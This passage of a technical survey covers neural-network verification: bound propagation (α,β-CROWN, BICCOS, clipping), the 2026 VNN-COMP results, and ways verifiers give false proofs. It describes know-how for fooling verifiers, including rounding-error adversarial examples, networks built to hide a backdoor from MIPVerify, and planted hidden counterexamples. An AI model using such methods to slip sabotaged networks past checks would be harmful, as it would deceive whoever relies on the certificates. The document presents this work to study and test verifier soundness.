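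*LipNeXt* (2026) certifies robustness by limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input, and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. Its radii, such as 36/255, limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a change of length 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by only 0.65/255.

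Randomised smoothing also works best for Euclidean distances, but its guarantee is statistical and covers a smoothed classifier built from the network, not the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the network gives that class with probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it is estimated by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used σ = 0.25, with 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on p that holds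 with 99.9% confidence, so up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. If the lower limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. With these settings, proving a radius of 0.25 requires a lower limit of about 84%, and even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 0.8. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks far too large for the verifiers described above.

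## Graphics processors, branch and bound and the yearly competition, 2020 to 2026

α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind many recent certified accuracies, does most of its work on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once. It multiplies matrices very quickly, but it is little help with a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Linear-programming solvers work in such chains. This is why solving one for every case had held back the verification of larger networks. Backward substitution, the method by which CROWN and DeepPoly compute linear bounds, consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, and a GPU can carry it out for many cases together.

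*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced nearly all the linear programs in branch and bound with bound propagation. Bound propagation gives looser bounds than a linear program, so the search needs more cases. It also cannot detect when the conditions of a case contradict each other, so even after splitting every neuron, the search can fail to rule out a case that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues tuned the bounds to tighten them, split on several neurons at once to fill the GPU, and called a linear-programming solver only to check for contradictions. Their program was about 30 times as fast as basic branch and bound with linear programs, and up to 3 times as fast as the best complete verifiers of the time.

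### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

CROWN uses a fixed rule to set α, the slope of each unstable ReLU's linear lower bound, to 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues introduced α-CROWN, which lets each slope take any value between 0 and 1 and improves it by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights.

In the toy network, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If both lower lines have slope α, then

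y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α

Slope 1, CROWN's choice here, gives y ≥ −2. The bound improves as α falls, so gradient ascent moves α to 0, where the bound equals the true minimum of y, 0. The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For y − x₁, the same calculation gives the lower bound (2α − 1)x₁, which is at least −|2α − 1|. Slope ½ makes this 0, which is again exact, but a rule that chooses only between slopes 0 and 1 can do no better than −1.

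Every setting of the slopes gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time. With the best slopes, the bound equals the optimum of the linear program with Planet's triangles if both use the same limits l and u on each neuron's input. α-CROWN can also tune the slopes that determine l and u, whereas a linear program takes these limits as given, so α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear programs that earlier verifiers solved. It cannot pass the convex relaxation barrier, because Salman and colleagues computed that barrier with the tightest possible limits for every neuron.

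### β-CROWN: using the split conditions

Splitting on a neuron adds a condition such as z₁ ≤ 0. CROWN uses this condition to replace the neuron's ReLU with zero, but it still computes its bounds over the whole input box, including points that violate the condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition to the bound using a nonnegative multiplier β.

Take the case z₁ ≤ 0 in the toy network and suppose that we want an upper bound on z₁ itself. Over the whole square, z₁ reaches 2. In this case −βz₁ is never negative, so adding it can only raise the value:

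z₁ ≤ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)z₁ ≤ 2|1 − β|

With β = 0 the bound is 2, as in CROWN. As β rises to 1, the bound falls to 0, the limit set by the condition. In a real network, the verifier uses one multiplier for each split, adds the corresponding terms during backward substitution, and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

The multipliers also expose contradictions. Suppose that the toy network had a third neuron, z₃ = x₁ − 0.1, and that a case required z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0. The first two conditions together force x₁ to be at most 0, and the third requires at least 0.1, so the case is empty. For any quantity g that we might want to bound from above,

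g ≤ g − βz₁ − βz₂ + 2βz₃ = g − 0.2β

Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound on g falls without limit, which can happen only if no input meets the conditions. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that their method is complete without the linear programs that Xu and colleagues still needed. They also proved that with the best slopes and multipliers, and with l and u fixed, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes all the split conditions.

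They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks from the first VNN-COMP, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives average times in seconds and the share of properties on which each program ran out of time.

| Program | Base | Timeouts | Wide | Timeouts | Deep | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear program per case, Bunel's neuron rule | 2,368 | 36% | 2,871 | 49% | 2,751 | 39% |
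| Xu and colleagues | 695 | 17% | 496 | 9% | 106 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, Bunel's neuron rule | 226 | 6% | 118 | 3% | 6.1 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, better neuron rule | 118 | 3% | 78 | 2% | 5.7 | 0% |

The better rule, called filtered smart branching, takes the neurons that Bunel's rule ranks highest, quickly computes the bounds that would result from splitting each, and picks the neuron with the best bounds.

On the Base network, the verifier that used linear programs examined about 1,000 cases per property on average. The fastest version of β-CROWN examined about 208,000 in a twentieth of the time, or roughly 4,000 times as many cases per second. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since most of the older figures come from their developers' own machines. The verifier that used linear programs also reached the time limit often, so its true averages would be higher.

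As a result, a somewhat loose bound that was very fast to compute, applied to a very large number of small cases, overtook the tighter relaxations. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, a semidefinite verifier proved 43.4% of 200 test images robust and needed more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust at 21 seconds per image, and attacks set an upper limit of 76.5% for any verifier. On another MNIST network, the strongest relaxation of several neurons at once proved 59.8% of 1,000 images robust, compared with 72.7% for β-CROWN and an upper limit of 73.2%.

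### Cutting planes

Tighter relaxations returned in a form suited to GPUs. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes some of a relaxation's false behaviour without removing any possible counterexample. Integer-programming solvers have long relied on cuts. GCP-CROWN (2022) made them usable in bound propagation by giving each cut a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for split conditions.

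BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. In the toy network's integer program, the switches δ₁ and δ₂ are 1 for active ReLUs and 0 for inactive ones. Suppose that the verifier has proved y ≤ 2.5 for the case in which both are active. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1

The program already requires the outputs of the ReLUs to be at most 2δ₁ and 2δ₂, so y is at most 2(δ₁ + δ₂). With the cut, y is at most 2 even if the switches may take fractional values, so proving one case also settles all the others.

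*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the same networks. On the adversarially trained MNIST network above, β-CROWN now proved 71.0% of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%, against an upper limit of 76.5% set by attacks. On the hardest of the CIFAR-10 networks, the figures were 47.0%, 49.5% and 51.0%, with a limit of 65.0%, so even BICCOS left 14.0% of the images undecided.

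### Clipping the input box

Verifiers of this kind usually compute the limits l and u for the hidden neurons once, at the start. Recomputing them for every case would tighten the bounds, but it would take much more computation because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. Zhou and colleagues found a way to update the limits with less computation, using linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

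On the toy network, the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 from backward substitution does not prove that y ≤ 2.5, but it does show that any counterexample must have x₁ > ½. The verifier can therefore discard three quarters of the square. On the remaining quarter, z₁ and z₂ lie between −½ and 2 instead of between −2 and 2, so the upper lines are lower and

y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + ½) + 0.8(z₂ + ½) = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

That completes the proof without any splits. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping because it keeps the input set a box. For one constraint, a simple formula gives the smallest box that contains all the inputs not yet verified.

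Sometimes a condition rules out part of the box, but the box still cannot shrink. In the toy network, z₁ ≤ 0 cuts off half the square along a diagonal, but the remaining triangle still touches all four sides. Complete clipping handles this case by computing bounds over the triangle itself. Suppose that a later neuron has the upper bound x₁ + ½x₂, which reaches 1.5 on the square. With a multiplier β ≥ 0 for the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the bound becomes |1 − β| + |½ − β|, which is 0.5 at β = ½. A best multiplier always lies at 0 or at a point where a coefficient changes sign, in this case ½ or 1, so the program can find one by sorting these points. If there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one test, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi under a limit of ten iterations, and gave bounds of similar accuracy.

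The next table compares α,β-CROWN without clipping and with complete clipping. Times are totals in seconds over the properties that it proved.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without | Time with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 169 |
| Stability of a neural controller | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 84 |
| Networks for database and video software | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 2,846 |

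On the controller benchmark, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the time by only 27%. In the last row, complete clipping made the verifier slower because each case took more work, while relaxed clipping removed fewer cases but cut the time to 1,194 seconds. On a much harder stability problem for a small drone, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after more than a billion cases.

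### How the competition works

Results like these are hard to compare between papers because each research group chooses its own networks, time limits and computers. VNN-COMP removes most of these differences. Teams submit their networks in the standard ONNX file format and their properties in VNN-LIB, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues list three machine options for 2026, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores and no GPU. Ten of the thirteen tools used a GPU.

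An instance is one property of one network with a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which in principle may total at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and there is no bonus for speed. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that breaks the property.

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. A benchmark's weight therefore does not depend on how many instances it has. In 2026, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers had 12 instances and one on classifying sentences had 1,080, so each instance in the first counted 90 times as much towards the overall result. Benchmarks enter the regular track if at least half the participants vote for them.

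VNN-LIB 2.0, new in 2026, can also express properties that involve several networks, or the same network applied to two inputs. Monotonicity, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output, compares one network's outputs on two inputs. The extended track included two benchmarks with such multi-network or two-input properties, based on the ACAS Xu networks.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top five tools and one that finished ninth.

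| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score, sometimes shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its lead over Vibecheck was 65.4 points, and 38.9 of these came from a single benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. It also won the extended track.

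Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, a deliberately plain program, as a baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the property. Without branch and bound, it solved 46% of all instances. On a set of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150, so that benchmark can hardly be used any more to tell good verifiers from basic ones.

The ACAS Xu benchmark covers the networks and ten properties that started this line of research. It consisted of 186 instances, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. Reluplex had found 36 violations in 2017, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those to which properties 2, 3 and 4 were not meant to apply. PyRAT took between 1.1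 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 instances, which appear to be property 1 on each network. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of that property.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck first entered the competition in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they told an AI system what they wanted and let it write the program. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and the work took two months.

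The program combines known techniques (bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN) with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It had the best score, or tied for it, on 15 benchmarks, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. nnenum, an older tool from the same research group, finished eleventh.

Verification suits this way of programming unusually well because the networks, properties and results of earlier competitions are public, so anyone can automatically test a new version against them. Bak also wrote nnenum's core method and helped to organise the competition, so the result does not show what someone without that expertise could have achieved. But it does suggest that matching most of the performance of a mature verifier no longer takes years of programming. A good competition record is only partial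 evidence that proofs from such a program can be trusted.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Overall scores are not comparable across years, because they measure each tool against that year's best tool on a changing set of benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular benchmarks and 7 ranked tools. The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and 13 ranked tools. α,β-CROWN won in both years, as it had in 2021.

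Individual benchmarks that stayed in the competition are a better guide. On ACAS Xu, most tools already proved between 134 and 138 instances in 2024, according to figures Zhou and colleagues collected, so they had little room to improve. NNV improved most, from 70 to 130. PyRAT went from 68 proved instances in 2024 to 88 in 2026 on CIFAR-100, and from 49 to 75 on TinyImageNet. PyRAT had switched to a GPU machine since 2025, so faster hardware may explain some of its improvement.

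On these networks, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, seems to be improving more slowly than the tools catching up with it. In their own tests, Zhou and colleagues proved 119 CIFAR-100 instances with β-CROWN and 131 with clipping and BICCOS combined. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 127. The machines were different, and the images may have been too, since the number of instances with known counterexamples differs slightly. Still, about 40 of the 200 instances remained undecided in each case.

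### How benchmarks make the task look harder or easier

α,β-CROWN solved 80.0% of the CIFAR-100 instances, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. This does not mean that it can decide robustness for 80% of CIFAR-100 images. The benchmark's designers first removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so only the more difficult ones were left. That is why SuperSimple, which begins its proofs with CROWN, found counterexamples there but proved nothing. On the other hand, the designers had used CROWN in training these networks, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary ones.

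Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark is even more selective. α,β-CROWN did best on it, solving 63.3% of the 60 instances. He chose them by sorting test images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, and made sure that 36 had needed more than 100 seconds, including 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. It had failed on only 5% of all the images he drew from. His selection also favours instances that are difficult for α,β-CROWN in particular, and different ones may be difficult for other verifiers.

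The transformer benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, as well as images whose robustness was easy to prove. Nearly every remaining property may well be true, but few are easy to prove. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. Because the set contains hardly any known violations, a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would rarely be caught, so ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that it has solved the benchmark.

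One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of the benchmark's instances, and PyRAT solved 94.

### What size of network can be verified

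The table shows several benchmarks from 2026, with the number of parameters, the number of inputs and the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
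| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |

The networks that the verifier solved completely include the largest in the table. It had the most difficulty with the transformers, which are some 1,800 times smaller. The number of parameters mainly determines how much time and memory each bound computation takes. The number of unstable ReLUs has more effect on how hard a network is to verify, as in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues.

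Verifiers can handle VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but the difficulty depends on the size of the allowed change to the input. The benchmark's 18 properties allow changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If one pixel changes, neurons in the early layers that do not depend on that pixel keep the same value, so a large part of the network needs no relaxation. All 18 instances turned out to be provable, and three other tools proved 15 or 16 of them.

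A small number of inputs also helps, because the verifier can then split the input box directly. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs.

Counterexamples can make a benchmark look more impressive than it is. One benchmark in the extended track, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found all six of its violations, and a fifth found some of them. Finding a violation takes only a successful attack, so the result does not show that any tool can prove properties at that size. For the traffic-sign classifiers, most of whose weights are restricted to −1 and 1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

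Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then pass the results through an exponential function. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation. To keep verification feasible, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and a simpler kind of normalisation than usual. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, is more than 13,000 times as large as the bigger of these transformers.

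The sentence-classification benchmark concerns chatbots but does not close this gap. Its networks detect, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network on boxes of such lists, not the language model that produces the lists, so a rewording of the same sentence can fall outside the box and the guarantee.

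## When the verifier itself is wrong, 2020 to 2026

Verifiers sometimes return "proved" for properties that are false, even when their method is sound in theory. One cause is rounding, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers use floating point. Another is bugs in the verifier's code.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common single-precision format. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

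Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. If this sum were the score for one class and another class scored 100, the two would tie under the first order, but the first class would score higher under the second.

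Software libraries choose the order of arithmetic operations that runs fastest on a given processor, so the same network file can produce slightly different scores on different machines. A proof about the exact scores may then not hold for the computed ones where two classes have nearly equal scores.

### Adversarial examples in boxes that a verifier had cleared

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such places systematically. They trained small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 2/255. The search had three steps:

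1. Take an image that MIPVerify declares robust and darken it until the verdict is about to change. Darkening it by less than another ten-millionth of its original brightness would make the verifier withdraw its claim.
2. Use the verifier to find an image in the box around the darkened one where the right class has almost the smallest possible lead.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to small patches of that image, and keep those that reduce the lead as the computer actually calculates it. Repeat this 1,000 times without leaving the box.

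The experiment used 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a convolution. The table shows how many images led to an adversarial example.

| Method and processor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| Default method, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm, GPU | 7 | 25 |

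The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases the network misclassified the image from step 2 before any random change.

These darkened images are artificial, and rounding errors this small do not affect the result for an image on which the right class has a clear lead. But Jia and Rinard proved that borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust on at least one input and does not give every input the same label. An attacker who controls the input can look for them.

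CROWN was harder to exploit because its looser bounds left a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. That margin disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that outputs two scores. In exact arithmetic, the first is always 0 within the box and the second is fixed at 0.0000001, so the second class always wins. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding errors could lift the first score above the second, and the search found adversarial examples for all five methods.

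In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what MIPVerify computed. They used these networks to hide a backdoor (a trigger that changes the network's answer) from the verifier. A company that relies on a verifier to approve networks from strangers could therefore install a sabotaged one.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

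Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger box than necessary, for instance with ε = 0.1 when the claim is only for 0.09999, is not a reliable remedy. The verifier's error may exceed the difference, and an attacker can magnify that error by scaling the network's scores.

A verifier can instead round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly do. In the three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 then lies between 100 and 101, and adding 0.4 again gives a range from 100 to 102. This range contains the exact sum, 100.8, and both rounded sums.

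PyRAT's developers also promise soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues they limit the promise to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a GPU machine in 2026, so the promise may not cover its results there.

Even careful rounding covers only the implementations that the verifier's developers anticipated. The Winograd algorithm, or a chip that keeps fewer digits, can produce errors outside the calculated range. Jia and Rinard therefore want developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the deployed network would still round, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic.

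Quantised networks avoid the mismatch by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed sum is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The verifier's results then match the network's exactly. However, in 2020 researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust.

### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

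Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding. The usual way to detect them is to compare verifiers, since a valid counterexample from one tool refutes a proof from another. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. In the 2023 competition, no participant found a counterexample to any of the vision-transformer properties, and Marabou reported proving all of them. Its result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

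Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe this case and offer a test that does not depend on other verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs that attacks would be unlikely to find. For each network, they drew random inputs with random labels and chose ten. They then picked a point near the edge of the box around each input and a wrong class for that point. Ten more inputs had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

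The training loss had two parts that pulled against each other:

- One part pushed the network to prefer the wrong class at the planted point, but only by 0.01. A larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
- The other was adversarial training on all 20 inputs, to remove every other counterexample. Defending against a new attack often reopened the way for older ones, so the training reused the altered inputs from the last 300 passes through the data.

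After training, they ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and discarded every planted point for which the attacks found a counterexample in its box. Of 260 planted points, 206 remained. In two networks they examined, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classified correctly, although the boxes had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

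They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The table lists every network on which a verifier reported a proof despite a hidden counterexample.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9, NeuralSAT 9 |
| Smooth activation (tanh) | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |
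| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When splitting the input box instead, α,β-CROWN still produced six false claims on the second network, and NeuralSAT produced three.

Both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which contained the error. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the average at each position. The library handled this correctly only when the window moved by exactly its own width. Otherwise, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the bug, because they agreed on most of the false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but nobody has established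 the cause.

The other verifiers made no false claims, although PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not process the transformers. None of the tools failed on the fully connected and plain convolutional ReLU networks, which contained 137 of the hidden counterexamples. The bugs were in the code for less common kinds of layer, which developers had probably tested less.

### Networks with known answers

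SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is built from 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Each formula becomes a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output can reach 1 on an input of zeros and ones only if the formula has a solution. The second output is positive for any input containing a value other than 0 or 1, and the property file excludes such inputs.

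Katz and colleagues used much the same construction to show that verification is NP-complete. A logic solver can settle the formula independently, so the right answer can be known before any neural-network verifier runs, including for properties that hold.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. PyRAT solved 89 and ran out of time or gave no answer on the rest. The organisers penalised SuperSimple for 14 answers and CORA for one. They are still considering whether to use known answers as the official ones in future competitions.

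### Penalised answers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list the following penalised answers in the regular track. The last column shows where most of them arose.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Main benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
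| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts in images (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The count of 1,135 includes both false proofs and claims of a violation for which the tool supplied no counterexample, or an invalid one. Mistakes of the second kind lose the tool points but would not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network.

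Agate's figure seems to be mostly of this kind. David Shriver, its developer, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples on any benchmark. On sentence classification, its 661 penalties almost match the 662 violations that other tools found, so Agate had probably found most of them too.

NeuralSAT's accepted counterexamples and penalties on that benchmark add up to 659, which fits the same explanation but does not rule out false proofs. The penalties outweighed its 963 correct answers and reduced its benchmark score to zero.

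α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had proposed. Of the 60 instances, it found counterexamples for 45, proved the property for 14, and was penalised for its answer on the remaining one.

A low number of penalties is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound. It had 204 of these answers accepted and received only two penalties. Most of the properties were presumably true, so its unproven answers earned the same points as proofs.

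### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also affects checking counterexamples, so earlier competitions accepted those that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. But this changed the property, and two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

The toy network's output y never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a verifier can prove this. Another tool might submit x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, for which y = 2.0001. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, this would count as a valid counterexample even though the property is true.

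Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the stated limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against other tools. Two tools can therefore still both earn points for opposite answers in borderline cases.

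The reference run is also subject to rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that keeping the software fixed makes its verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on one particular implementation.

### A precise language for properties

Verifiers can also disagree because they read the same property file differently. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. A file could not state whether its variables stood for real or floating-point numbers. The format also lacked a precise definition of the mathematical problem each file described, so nobody could prove that a verifier was solving the right one.

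A VNN-LIB 2.0 file starts with the language version, then declares each network with its inputs and outputs, and ends with the conditions a counterexample must meet. For example, the line `(declare-input X float32 [2])` declares two single-precision inputs. Typing rules prevent a file from mixing number types incorrectly, and a formal semantics gives each file one mathematical meaning. Roy and colleagues wrote these definitions in Agda, a theorem prover, to check that they are consistent.

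The network is stored in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics and changes from version to version. Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB relative to what they call a network theory, a list of everything a network format has to supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes. When ONNX changes, only this part needs an update. They also show how to derive a version for real numbers, so when a proof ignores rounding, that assumption can at least be explicit.

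A working group has been writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Until that semantics exists, an ONNX file can specify single precision without specifying the order in which the network adds numbers.

Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, though some tools fell back on the old format when they could not parse the new one. The organisers hope to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027.

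### Proofs that another program can check

None of these measures lets a user confirm a particular proof. A verifier can make this possible by producing a certificate, a record that a small independent program can use to check the result. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

The certificate for each case in Marabou's search relies on Farkas' lemma. The version used here concerns a set of equations A·V = 0 in which every variable in V has a lower and an upper limit. Either some values within the limits satisfy all the equations, or there is a list of multipliers w, one per equation, that proves no such values exist. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. It then sets every variable to whichever limit makes the left-hand side of the sum largest. If this maximum is below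 zero, the left-hand side can't equal zero for any values within the limits, so the case contains no counterexample.

For the toy network, let r₁ and r₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. The equations are

(1) x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

(2) x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0

(3) r₁ + r₂ − y = 0

An active first ReLU adds (4) z₁ − r₁ = 0, and an active second one adds (5) z₂ − r₂ = 0. To prove that y stays below 2.5, suppose that y is at least 2.5. Three cases cover all the inputs:

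| Case | Equations to add | Sum | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ ≤ 0, so r₁ = 0 | 3 | r₁ + r₂ − y | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, so r₂ = 0 | 3 | r₁ + r₂ − y | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 1 to 5 | 2x₁ − y | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In the last case the certificate is the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The solver gets such vectors with almost no extra computation, because simplex works by multiplying equations and adding them.

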